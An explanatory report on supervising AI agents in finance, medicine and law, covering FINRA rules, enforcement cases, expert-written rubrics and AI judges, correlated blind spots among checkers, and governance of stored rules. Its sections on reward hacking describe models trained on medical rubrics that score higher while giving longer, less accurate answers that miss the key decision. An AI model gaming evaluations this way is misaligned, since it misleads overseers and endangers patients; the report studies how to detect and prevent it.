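The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has binding rules that apply to AI agents without mentioning them. Its Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed and suited to its business. A qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, must review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing, though the firm can use a risk-based method to choose which ones to examine closely. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

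The report suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs, with regular checks for errors. If a firm discovers that one version made a mistake, it can use the version record to find the affected work without searching everything. For agents, the report also advises firms to consider where a person should step in and how to limit what an agent can do.

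Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, adds in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack tacit knowledge and may be less transparent and predictable than supervisors normally assume. A new broker might hesitate when an elderly client suddenly wants to move her savings, even if no written procedure tells him to. A supervisor can't count on an agent to do the same. Some firms are exploring agents that monitor trading for misconduct, so one agent might supervise another that misses the same warning signs.

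Ruppert lists agents that execute trades among those that firms are beginning to explore. FINRA's newest advice, in its 2027 report, is more cautious and suggests keeping agents away from systems that trade, make payments or change accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The report also recommends detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. Ruppert's observations create no new requirements, and FINRA presents the later safeguards as suggestions. But a firm that gave an agent access to trading without any of these safeguards would find it hard to argue, after an accident, that its supervision was reasonably designed.

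### How firms review AI work in practice

According to Almazora, a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told the regulator they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. In FINRA's previous report, the most common use was summarising documents and extracting information. This use is also the most likely to give several reviewers the same incomplete information.

Much less is known about how carefully people check the results. In a survey reported by Sagalow (2026), in *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem*, 85% of responding firms named AI as a top compliance priority, and 37% named cybersecurity. These figures measure firms' concern about AI, not how carefully they check its work. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight.

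In a 2024 survey of about 120 financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% had somebody accountable for their approach to AI, but only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used. In 2025, the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, examined how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including AI. It found that the firms generally did not measure how the tools affected audit quality. Neither the survey nor the review measured how often human reviewers catch AI errors, and both predate most of today's agents.

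Regulators seem to have publicly penalized very few financial firms, if any, for failing to check a language model's work. Older cases about automation show what they might object to. In 2021, FINRA ordered the brokerage Robinhood to pay about $70 million for several failures. One was its use of "option account approval bots" with only limited oversight by principals. The bots decided whether customers could trade options, a risky type of investment, and often approved customers whose information was inconsistent or illogical. A principal who had read a few dozen applications closely might well have noticed these errors.

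In January 2025, the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees had identified weaknesses in the firm's investment models by 2019 but evidently lacked the influence to get them fixed, and the firm did not address them until 2023. Meanwhile, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which cost some clients money. The firm repaid those clients $165 million.

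The best-known AI failure at an accounting firm was a report on the welfare system that Deloitte's Australian consulting business produced for the federal government in 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The government had already accepted and published it when Christopher Rudge, an academic in Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor he knew of with a book that didn't exist. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee.

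## Turning expert judgement into written standards and automated checks

Christopher Rudge spotted the invented book in Deloitte's report because he happened to know of the professor named as its author. Software could check that every book in a report exists. It is much harder to write down how a lender who knows the shop-fitting trade comes to doubt a borrower. If experts could put more of that judgement into words, junior staff and AI systems could apply it to work that no expert has time to read.

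### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but can't explain how. Professional judgement is partly like this. A physician may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can name a symptom. Experts also have tacit knowledge that they could easily put into words but haven't written down, such as which of a bank's customers pay late every August and never default.

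Programmers had trouble capturing expert judgement in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems that applied if–then rules drawn from long interviews with specialists. Some worked well in narrow fields. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics, and in a 1979 test outside specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own experts. But the interviews were slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the early work, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. Specialists left out steps that had become automatic and gave tidy reasons that did not match what they did. One physician, who taught diagnosis one way and practised it another, admitted to the researcher Paul Johnson that they did not know how they made diagnoses. The physician made up plausible procedures for students and hoped the students would turn them into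 ones that worked.

A language model can apply a standard written in ordinary English, so programmers no longer need to reduce it to hundreds of rules, but somebody still has to get the standard from the experts. Gren and Dobslaw (2026), in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, report that when senior experts have to agree on what the AI should answer, they often find that they interpret their organisation's policy differently from one another. Gren and Dobslaw suggest having the AI propose test cases, such as an intake form for a child whose parents are divorced, because experts may find it easier to react to a case than to list every exception. Their advice draws on early projects, and they give no measurements of how well it works.

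### Asking about cases instead of rules

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods in which the interviewer presents a real case to an expert and asks what she noticed, how the case differs from others she has seen, and what would have changed her mind. Kahneman and Klein describe its use with neonatal nurses who at first could not explain how they recognised infections. When interviewers asked about particular babies, the nurses named a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

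Suppose an interviewer shows an experienced physician the chart of the 71-year-old woman on metformin, with the agent's recommendation to renew the full dose. If the interviewer asks for a general rule, the physician says to check kidney function, but she says much more when asked about this chart.

| Interviewer's question | Physician's answer | Draft criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What did you notice first? | Her eGFR fell 17 points in six months | Compare the latest eGFR with earlier results as well as with the label |
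| What if it had been 41 for two years? | I'd renew a lower dose and test again in three months | Treat a rapid fall differently from a stable low result |
| What would let you renew the full dose? | A repeat test back near 58, after a stomach bug, say | Ask about recent illness and repeat the test first |
| What might a new doctor miss? | A scan with contrast dye next week | Ask about planned scans |

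The interviewer then tries the criteria on other charts. Another patient's eGFR has also fallen by 17 points, from 95 to 78, and the physician renews his metformin without hesitation. The criterion about rapid falls must therefore also specify the eGFR level. A second physician may set a different threshold. If the first physician adds that something in the woman's voice on the phone worried her, the interviewer may be unable to turn that into a usable criterion.

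Experts also need to check the written result, and they may do it badly. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes software specialists who skimmed the start of a 2,500-word AI-written account of an old program and said it looked good. It recommends asking the expert to confirm or correct each extracted rule, which takes the same time and leaves a record of what she checked. That record may also help to automate her job, which is another instance of the codifier's curse.

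### From interviews to an AI judge

Forum AI, a company that builds expert-based evaluations of AI models, has turned this kind of interview into a longer procedure. Goldfarb and colleagues, who all work with the company, describe it as follows.

1. Senior practitioners judge real AI answers and explain their reasoning. The company has done several hundred hours of these interviews across different fields.
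2. A small internal group turns the recurring patterns of reasoning into draft standards. Each has a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons.
3. Other experts, mostly people who did not help write the standards, use them to label sample answers. A senior expert settles disagreements.
4. If the experts disagree too often when they work separately, the group rewrites the standard.
5. Engineers adjust an AI judge until it matches the experts' labels about as well as the experts match each other, or stops improving. They may not change the standards at this stage, so nobody can bend them to suit the judge.

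Agreement between experts is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If two experts disagree on 10% of answers and would disagree on 50% by chance, α is 0.8. Goldfarb and colleagues aim for at least 0.67. They score the AI judge by F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's labels in a category that are right) with recall (the share of items in that category that the judge finds):

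F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Their target is 0.70. They tested the method on how AI models report the news.

| Standard | Agreement between two experts (α) | AI judge against expert consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source controlled by a state | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Answer politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

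The experts fell just short of the target on political lean. Each row is based on roughly 100 to 160 items, so the figures are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for state control runs from 0.52 to 0.83. The judge's score on source types drops to 0.75 if all six categories count equally, which suggests that the judge does worse on the rarer ones.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to devise their own ratings of source quality from a short description and some examples. The expert-guided judge scored 0.79 at detecting bad sources, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the experts. Claude Code scored 0.03 and Codex 0.30. But the coding agents saw neither the experts' standards nor any labelled cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether the standards or the labelled cases made the difference. The scores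 also depend on the experts' own definition of a bad source. The expert-guided judge's ratings of the quality of sourcing in whole answers correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings (0.37).

The news results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on prescriptions or legal briefs, because deciding whether a website belongs to a think tank is much easier than deciding whether a falling eGFR should stop a prescription renewal. Goldfarb and colleagues also have a standard for factual accuracy, which would matter most to a physician or a lawyer, but they have not yet published results for it. Forum AI also has an interest in showing that its method works.

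### Scoring an agent's steps against guidelines

Medicine already has many written standards in its clinical guidelines, so Zhang and colleagues could skip the interviews. Their system, GLEAN, estimates the probability that an agent's diagnosis is right from how well each of the agent's steps fits the guidelines for that diagnosis.

GLEAN first retrieves one or more guidelines that match the final diagnosis. For each step, such as ordering a scan, it prompts a language model to say whether the step fits the guideline, given what the agent knew at the time. The rating *s* is the model's probability of answering "yes" rather than "no". If there are several guidelines, GLEAN uses both the average and the lowest rating. It converts the ratings to log odds and adds them up, halving a step's weight for every later step. With a single guideline and *T* steps, the total is

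*S* = Σ 0.5^(*T*−*t*) × log [*s*ₜ / (1 − *s*ₜ)]

A logistic regression, fitted to 100 cases in which the right diagnosis is known, then turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*wS* + *b*))

Suppose an agent takes three steps with ratings of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. Their log odds are 1.39, −0.41 and 2.20, and with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 they add up to 2.34. If the regression had set *w* to 0.8 and *b* to −0.5, the diagnosis would have an 80% chance of being right. If the first step had been rated 0.1 instead, the chance would be 66%. The discount is meant to reduce noise from early steps, when the agent knows little, but it also limits how much a bad start can lower the score.

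When the result is uncertain, GLEAN adds another guideline and compares the agent's steps with guidelines for competing diagnoses. An agent that diagnoses an inflamed gallbladder loses credit if its steps fit an inflamed pancreas just as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested GLEAN on real patients' hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a large database. The cases covered diverticulitis and inflammation of the gallbladder and pancreas. Two open-weight Qwen models were the agents, and the test used 2,000 diagnoses from each, half of them wrong. The table shows results for the smaller model. AUROC is the chance that a correct diagnosis scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

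| Method | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the diagnosis is right | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Agreement among 16 attempts at the diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| GLEAN, with extra checks on uncertain cases | 0.93 | 0.10 |

With three guidelines, GLEAN separated right from wrong diagnoses better than every alternative, including two scoring models trained for the purpose, for all three diseases and both models. With one guideline, it did slightly worse on the pancreas cases than a simpler method that showed the model the guideline once. Using GLEAN to pick the best of 16 diagnoses raised average accuracy across the two models from 55.6% to 77.5%, compared with about 70% for picking the most common answer.

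However, a hospital could not rely on GLEAN's probabilities as stated, because half the diagnoses in the test were wrong. If the calibration reflects that mix, and an agent in a clinic is right nine times in ten, a diagnosis that GLEAN rates at 50% would have a 90% chance of being right. The calibration also depends on which agent made the diagnosis. When the larger model judged the smaller one's work instead of its own, the average gap between stated and actual accuracy rose from 5.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The hospital would therefore need a new set of labelled cases whenever its supplier changed the model.

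Three clinicians who reviewed 50 cases with GLEAN's scores rated its overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors with the scores than without them.

### Rubrics written by physicians

Guidelines don't cover what belongs in the notes of a particular visit, so experts may have to write criteria for each case. The best-known collection of such criteria is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), HealthBench grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 physician-written criteria, and its AI grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. PRBench (2025) uses expert-written rubrics for tasks in law and finance.

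Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested whether such rubrics capture what their writers think. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, an agent that turns recordings of medical visits into chart entries. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, most of them real. For each case, a clinician read several versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria with weights. An AI judge then scored notes by the formula

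score = 100 × Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of a criterion and *sᵢ*, between 0 and 1, is how well the note meets it. The judge scored both notes three times. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note beat the highest score for the worst.

Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Nearly half the time, the clinicians' written criteria did not reliably reproduce their own choice, even though they had just compared the two notes. The judge was probably responsible for some of these failures, and some pairs of notes may have been almost equally good. But the clinicians also said that parts of their reasoning were hard to write down. In the companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), they named treatment plans and patients' emotions, and one complained that rubrics for treatment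 plans tended to be "very generic".

Each accepted clinician rubric took about 18 minutes and cost roughly $29.50. A language model could write one for two cents, and in later experiments its rubrics ranked notes much as the clinicians' did. The correlation between model and clinician rankings was 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians. Agreement between clinicians is a low bar, because a correlation of 0.4 on this scale means that, ignoring ties, two rubrics put about 70% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. By then the notes had also improved so much that the median score was about 95%, which left little difference between them to rank. These rubrics test whether a note records the visit faithfully, not whether the physician made the right decision.

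### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can only reward or penalise what its writer thought of. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted a single medical error in each of many AI answers, then scored the original and altered versions with the rubrics of HealthBench and two other benchmarks. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the most common result was a tie. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe version. The AUROC, which measures how well the scores separated the two versions, was 0.60 on HealthBench, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11.

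Rubrics did best on errors that their writers could foresee, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they detected least well, although clinicians agreed that these mattered. Nobody can list every wrong dose in advance. The physician's criteria for the metformin patient have the same gap. An agent could compare the eGFR results, ask about illness and scans, then recommend ten times the right dose and still meet every criterion.

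Adding a criterion for each type of error helped, but that meant telling the grader what to look for. The graders also flagged real studies as fabricated if the studies were published after the graders' training ended. In another experiment, software split the answers into claims and searched for evidence on each one. The software found about 78% of the planted errors in pairs that the rubric had scored equally. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some flags may have been correct, but a physician would still have had to check every flag.

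### Higher scores and worse answers

Rubrics become less reliable when developers train a model to score well on them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics and had three leading AI models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised it for being wrong.

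*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes high scores for bad answers to the way graders add up points. Suppose a rubric gives one point for sending a feverish newborn to hospital and nine for other advice. An answer that gives all the other advice but never mentions the hospital scores 90%. In the study's experiments, training a small model on summed points raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to test whether an answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

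The study proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If the hospital criterion is in a group of four, an answer that misses it loses four points instead of one and scores 60%. Grouping, together with a clause in each group that rules out serious failures, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a simpler approach, leaving out some criteria at random during training so that the model can't learn to satisfy a fixed list.

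A clinic that never trains a model can have the same problem. Its supplier may have trained the agent on public rubrics, or its own staff may keep rewriting the agent's instructions until the score goes up. Forum AI guards against this by keeping its test questions secret and replacing about a third of them over time.

### Guidelines that have gone out of date

Until 2016, the US label for metformin ruled the drug out for women whose serum creatinine was 1.4 mg/dL or higher. The FDA then replaced that limit with the eGFR thresholds. An automated check built on the old label would consistently reject renewals that the current label leaves to the prescriber's judgement. Zhang and colleagues warn that guidelines may be flawed or outdated. GLEAN cannot detect this because it treats a departure from the guideline as evidence of a mistake.

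*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI judge limited to the text it is given can't tell whether a dose matches current prescribing information, and it favours judges that can look things up. Lookup would help with a drug label published online, but not with a bank's lending policy that changed at a meeting last week and hasn't been written down yet. Someone has to be responsible for keeping each standard current.

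### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Organisations often add a second AI judge in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. Suppose each judge misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is φ,

share missed by both = *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

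*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI models from seven families. At that correlation, two judges that each miss 20% of mistakes would both miss about 10% of them (0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16), compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

| Relation between the two judges' misses | Missed by both | Escaped errors per 1,000 flawed outputs |
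|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 40 |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 10% | 102 |
| Identical | 20% | 200 |

In the middle row, the second judge catches 98 of the 200 errors that the first one missed. If the judges were independent, it would catch 160.

More judges help even less. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For nine judges this comes to about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of questions.

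The correlation may be quite different for professional work. Kohli's questions were about whether one sentence followed from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so the models may have had the better answer in a few of the shared "errors".

An agent and its judge can share blind spots. In the main GLEAN tests, they were the same model, but GLEAN still worked because the guidelines supplied information that the model did not use on its own. When the guideline text was left blank, GLEAN's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.63. A hospital that wants an independent check may therefore gain more from giving the judge a good source than from buying a second model.

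It can also measure the correlation by giving both checkers the same planted errors. If each misses 40 out of 200, and 20 of those are the same errors, φ is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38. A second checker that misses more errors can still be the better choice if its misses overlap less with the first checker's. A pharmacist who misses 30% of errors, independently of the first checker, would leave 6% uncaught by both, compared with 10% for a second AI that misses 20% but shares half of those misses with the first checker.

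## Who controls recorded expert knowledge

The written source that makes an AI judge useful often consists of corrections that an organisation's own experts made while doing their jobs. The organisation usually owns the file of corrections, but it must still decide who may turn a correction into a rule, and its clients and staff may object to what the file contains.

### What organisations record

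| Record | Example | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' corrections | A credit officer removes a property sale from a borrower's earnings | Her reason for doing it |
| Annotated cases | A physician marks the fall in eGFR on an old chart and explains why it matters | Ordinary cases, which nobody bothers to annotate |
| Playbooks | A law firm lists the liability clause it prefers and the weakest version it will accept | When an experienced lawyer would ignore the list |
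| Instruction files, which an agent reads before a task | "Compare the latest kidney result with earlier ones" | Who wrote the instruction and whether it still holds |
| Logs of staff at work | Clicks, keystrokes and screenshots | Nearly all of the thinking |

Corrections are the cheapest to collect, because experts make them anyway. Logs collect far more and reveal much less about judgement.

Financial firms must keep some records even if they no longer want them. American brokerage firms, for example, must keep business communications for at least three years. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the unsettled question of when AI outputs, chatbot exchanges and agents' activity become records that a firm must keep.

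### From one edit to a rule

In the memo on the loan to the shop-fitting company, a senior credit officer removes the warehouse sale from earnings, which lowers the coverage ratio below the bank's minimum. So far the bank has one corrected memo.

An analyst asks her why she made the change, and she replies that a company can sell its warehouse only once. The analyst drafts a rule telling the agent to leave property sales out of earnings, and tests it on old files. One file belongs to a house builder, and the rule removes all its earnings because selling property is its business. The analyst adds an exception for such borrowers, the head of credit policy approves the second version, and the agent applies it to the bank's next 6,000 loans.

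About 300 of those borrowers sold property. Without the rule, the agent would have wrongly counted the proceeds in 120 memos. If 15 of the 300 were builders, the first version of the rule would have removed those 120 errors and created 15 new ones. The new errors would have been harder to find, because the bank would have refused loans to creditworthy builders and never learned that they would have repaid.

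### Approving, changing and retiring a rule

Somebody other than the officer should approve the rule, because it affects hundreds of loans and the officer judged only one. That person needs authority over lending policy and time to read the test results. Anyone who works with the agent should be able to propose a rule, and probably to suspend one, since a suspension only sends the affected cases to a person.

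For the warehouse rule, the bank might keep this record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Leave property sales out of earnings |
| Exception | Borrowers whose business is selling property |
| Origin | Senior credit officer's edit to one memo, with her reason |
| Approved by | Head of credit policy |
| Dissent | A regional officer would count sales that recur every few years |
| Version | 2 (version 1 had no exception) |
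| Review date | In 12 months, or when accounting rules change |

The entry on dissent is easy to leave out. If the bank stores only the majority's view, the agent will apply it as confidently to cases that divide the experts as to cases on which they agree. The bank could have the agent calculate the coverage ratio with and without the disputed item. A retail chain that sells a shop every few years might have a ratio of 1.4 with the sale and 1.3 without it. Both pass the bank's minimum of 1.25, so the disagreement doesn't matter. If the ratios were 1.4 and 1.1, the agent would escalate the case.

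Rules also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, as the old creatinine limit for metformin did. But an agent that dropped the warehouse rule on its review date would start making the 120 errors again. It is safer to send the affected memos to an officer until somebody renews or replaces the rule. Microsoft suggests comparing a software system's written rules with its behaviour in use, which exposes both undocumented behaviour and documented behaviour that never occurs. A bank could likewise compare its written rules with its approvers' decisions. If approvers override a rule in a third of cases, either the rule is wrong or they have misunderstood it.

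Professional rules do not clearly settle who is responsible for a faulty stored rule. A physician who signs a bad renewal can't defend herself merely by pointing to the hospital's instruction file, and the hospital may be negligent for having written it. A law firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to supervise, and this duty arguably covers the instructions they give an agent. Within an organisation, it would be sensible to hold the approver responsible for the rule and the signer responsible for applying it to the case in front of her. The expert whose edit inspired the rule should not be held responsible unless she also approved it, because she will stop explaining her edits if she expects blame for every later use of them.

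No published study appears to have tested such arrangements for agents' instructions in medicine, law or finance. The closest development in banking is a "nutrition label" that describes data and its sources, an idea from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body. *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the idea is starting to become popular. A bank could use such a label to learn where a correction came from, but not whether anyone competent had approved the rule built on it.

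### Employers, clients and patients

In the United States, an employer owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs. Copyright protects the wording of a correction but not the idea behind it. Trade secret law can protect the information itself if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A bank's file of corrections could qualify. An officer who moves to a competitor must leave that file behind, but she can still use her general skill at reading accounts, including knowing to distrust warehouse sales. It is harder to classify what she remembers about particular customers, such as which ones pay late every August.

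Owning a file doesn't entitle an organisation to use everything in it. Lawyers must keep information about a client's case confidential. The client also holds attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyer and client about legal advice out of court. In Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association said a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

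A playbook can also leak a client's confidential information. For example, a lawyer might record that a client, a manufacturer, rejected a $5 million limit on its liability but will accept $2 million if pressed. If an agent at the same firm later negotiates for one of the manufacturer's suppliers, it could use that note to help the supplier at the manufacturer's expense. The firm can safely keep the general lesson about how to argue over liability limits, but it has to separate that lesson from the client's position, because a correction usually contains both.

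American hospitals may use identifiable patient records to improve their own care. A supplier that wants to train a product for other customers generally needs either the patients' authorisation or records without identifying details. One standard method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates. An instruction to investigate a 17-point fall in eGFR over six months contains none of these, so it can stay as written. An annotated chart may have to be edited, because a physician's notes can identify a patient who has a rare disease or an unusual job.

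The people doing the work also have rights, which vary by country. Under European and British data protection law, an employer needs a lawful basis for recording staff. Consent seldom provides one, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The employer usually must show that it needs the recording for a legitimate purpose and that this purpose outweighs the intrusion. It also can't freely reuse recordings for a new purpose, such as training an agent on recordings made to settle complaints. American federal law gives most private-sector employees much less protection. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, but not to get their consent.

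### Recording staff at work

In April 2026, Meta began recording its American employees' computer use to train AI agents. Its software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told an employee there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop. Two days after the recording began, Meta announced that it would cut about a tenth of its workforce.

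The staff's *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* says nobody provided a completed privacy review when employees asked which ones the company had done. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions, but the memo announcing this gave no criteria for granting them, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

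Later that month, Meta discovered that staff across the company could open some of the data, including private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, but suspended the programme on 22 June. It was still suspended in September, and Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that participation would be optional if the programme returned. Accounts conflict over whether the recordings were ever used to train a model.

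Meta wanted examples of people choosing from menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A bank or hospital that copied the method would learn little about its experts' professional judgement, and its screenshots would contain many borrowers' accounts or patients' charts.

Managers can also misread what they record. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a clinic pharmacist, Lannie Duong, who reviewed the blood work of patients with chronic conditions and adjusted their medicines, often through an interpreter. Her managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. She presumably spent some of that time on checks that catch problems such as a falling eGFR, and an agent trained to match the fastest appointments would learn to skip those checks.

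In Britain, Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score its staff's calls with customers against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). Employees and unions have objected to the surveillance. This is not a documented case of training an AI agent, but a firm with such recordings and scores would have much of what it needed to train one. The calls also contain customers' legal problems, so customers' consent matters as well as the staff's.

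### Expertise by the hour

AI companies also pay professionals to write tasks, reference answers and rubrics for work that no program can test, such as a financial analysis. Mercor, a large intermediary, has had OpenAI and Anthropic as customers.

| Work | Advertised or reported pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights lawyers, highest listed rate | $400 |
| Finance specialists at Mercor | $60–180 |
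| Machine-learning specialists at Mercor | $70–120 |
| AI trainers in general | $20–200 |

Mercor has said that it pays out more than $2 million a day and that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. That averages roughly $470 per person per week, which is less than five hours' work at $100 an hour. For most people, then, this is either a side job or one that pays well below the headline rates. The first figure comes from EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* and the others from Token Runner.

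The terms can be harsh. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), follows a former content marketer under the pseudonym Katya. She had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Nobody told her whose AI she was training. Her project stopped after two days, and a supervisor cancelled it several days later. Her next offer, on a Sunday evening, gave her 45 minutes to sign the contract and join a training call. Permanent staff fared no better at Elon Musk's company xAI, which dismissed at least 500 AI tutors, mostly generalists, in September 2025 while promising to hire more specialists.

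In May 2025, workers in California filed a class action accusing Surge AI, a data company, of wrongly classifying them as independent contractors. That September, Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee, alleging that he had taken confidential documents about Scale's customers.

Disputes may also arise over the files that contractors hand in. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes a request for actual documents from past or current jobs, along with the original instructions. OpenAI offered a tool to help contractors remove confidential details. But the contractor often doesn't own the document, and removing names may not be enough, since a credit memo without the borrower's name still shows how the bank values a warehouse.

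A large American financial services firm, a utility and a software company each refused AI companies' requests for data, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026). Firms that hold expert knowledge fear helping to train a future competitor. Refusal protects a firm's files better than its know-how, because employees can pass on what they know. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds full-time employees among those who train AI in their spare time. A loan officer who writes rubrics in the evening can teach a model to question property sales without copying any of her bank's files. Her contract may forbid outside work, but trade secret law would probably not stop her from using her general skill.

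### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a way for an organisation to keep its experts' corrections and use them to decide how much freedom an agent gets. The agent first watches a professional at work and then earns autonomy separately for each skill. Weber and Taneja both work for the AI company Pheo.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
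|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watch, without producing anything | Guides it |
| Sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepare work meant for use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Act alone under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

Each correction goes into a store that belongs to the organisation, and the agent consults that store on later tasks. A correction changes the agent's behaviour within hours and is easy to undo. Once there are enough corrections, the organisation can also use them to retrain the model. It can trace every update to a particular correction or decision.

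A person must authorise the first step, from observing to the sandbox. After that, promotion depends on the correction rate:

ρ = outputs that needed correction / outputs in the window

A window is a fixed number of consecutive outputs. The agent moves up a tier only if ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier, ρ is at or below a set limit, and a person authorises the change. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough of the outputs must also reach a minimum score. The agent moves down automatically if ρ rises too high or it meets cases that are too unfamiliar.

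If corrections are counted per 100 memos and the limit for promotion is 5%, an agent that needed 12, 9, 7 and then 4 corrections would qualify. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Either could produce the fall in this example.

| Per 100 memos, first window → fourth window | Agent improves | Reviewer grows careless |
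|---|---|---|
| Memos with an error | 15 → 5 | 15 → 15 |
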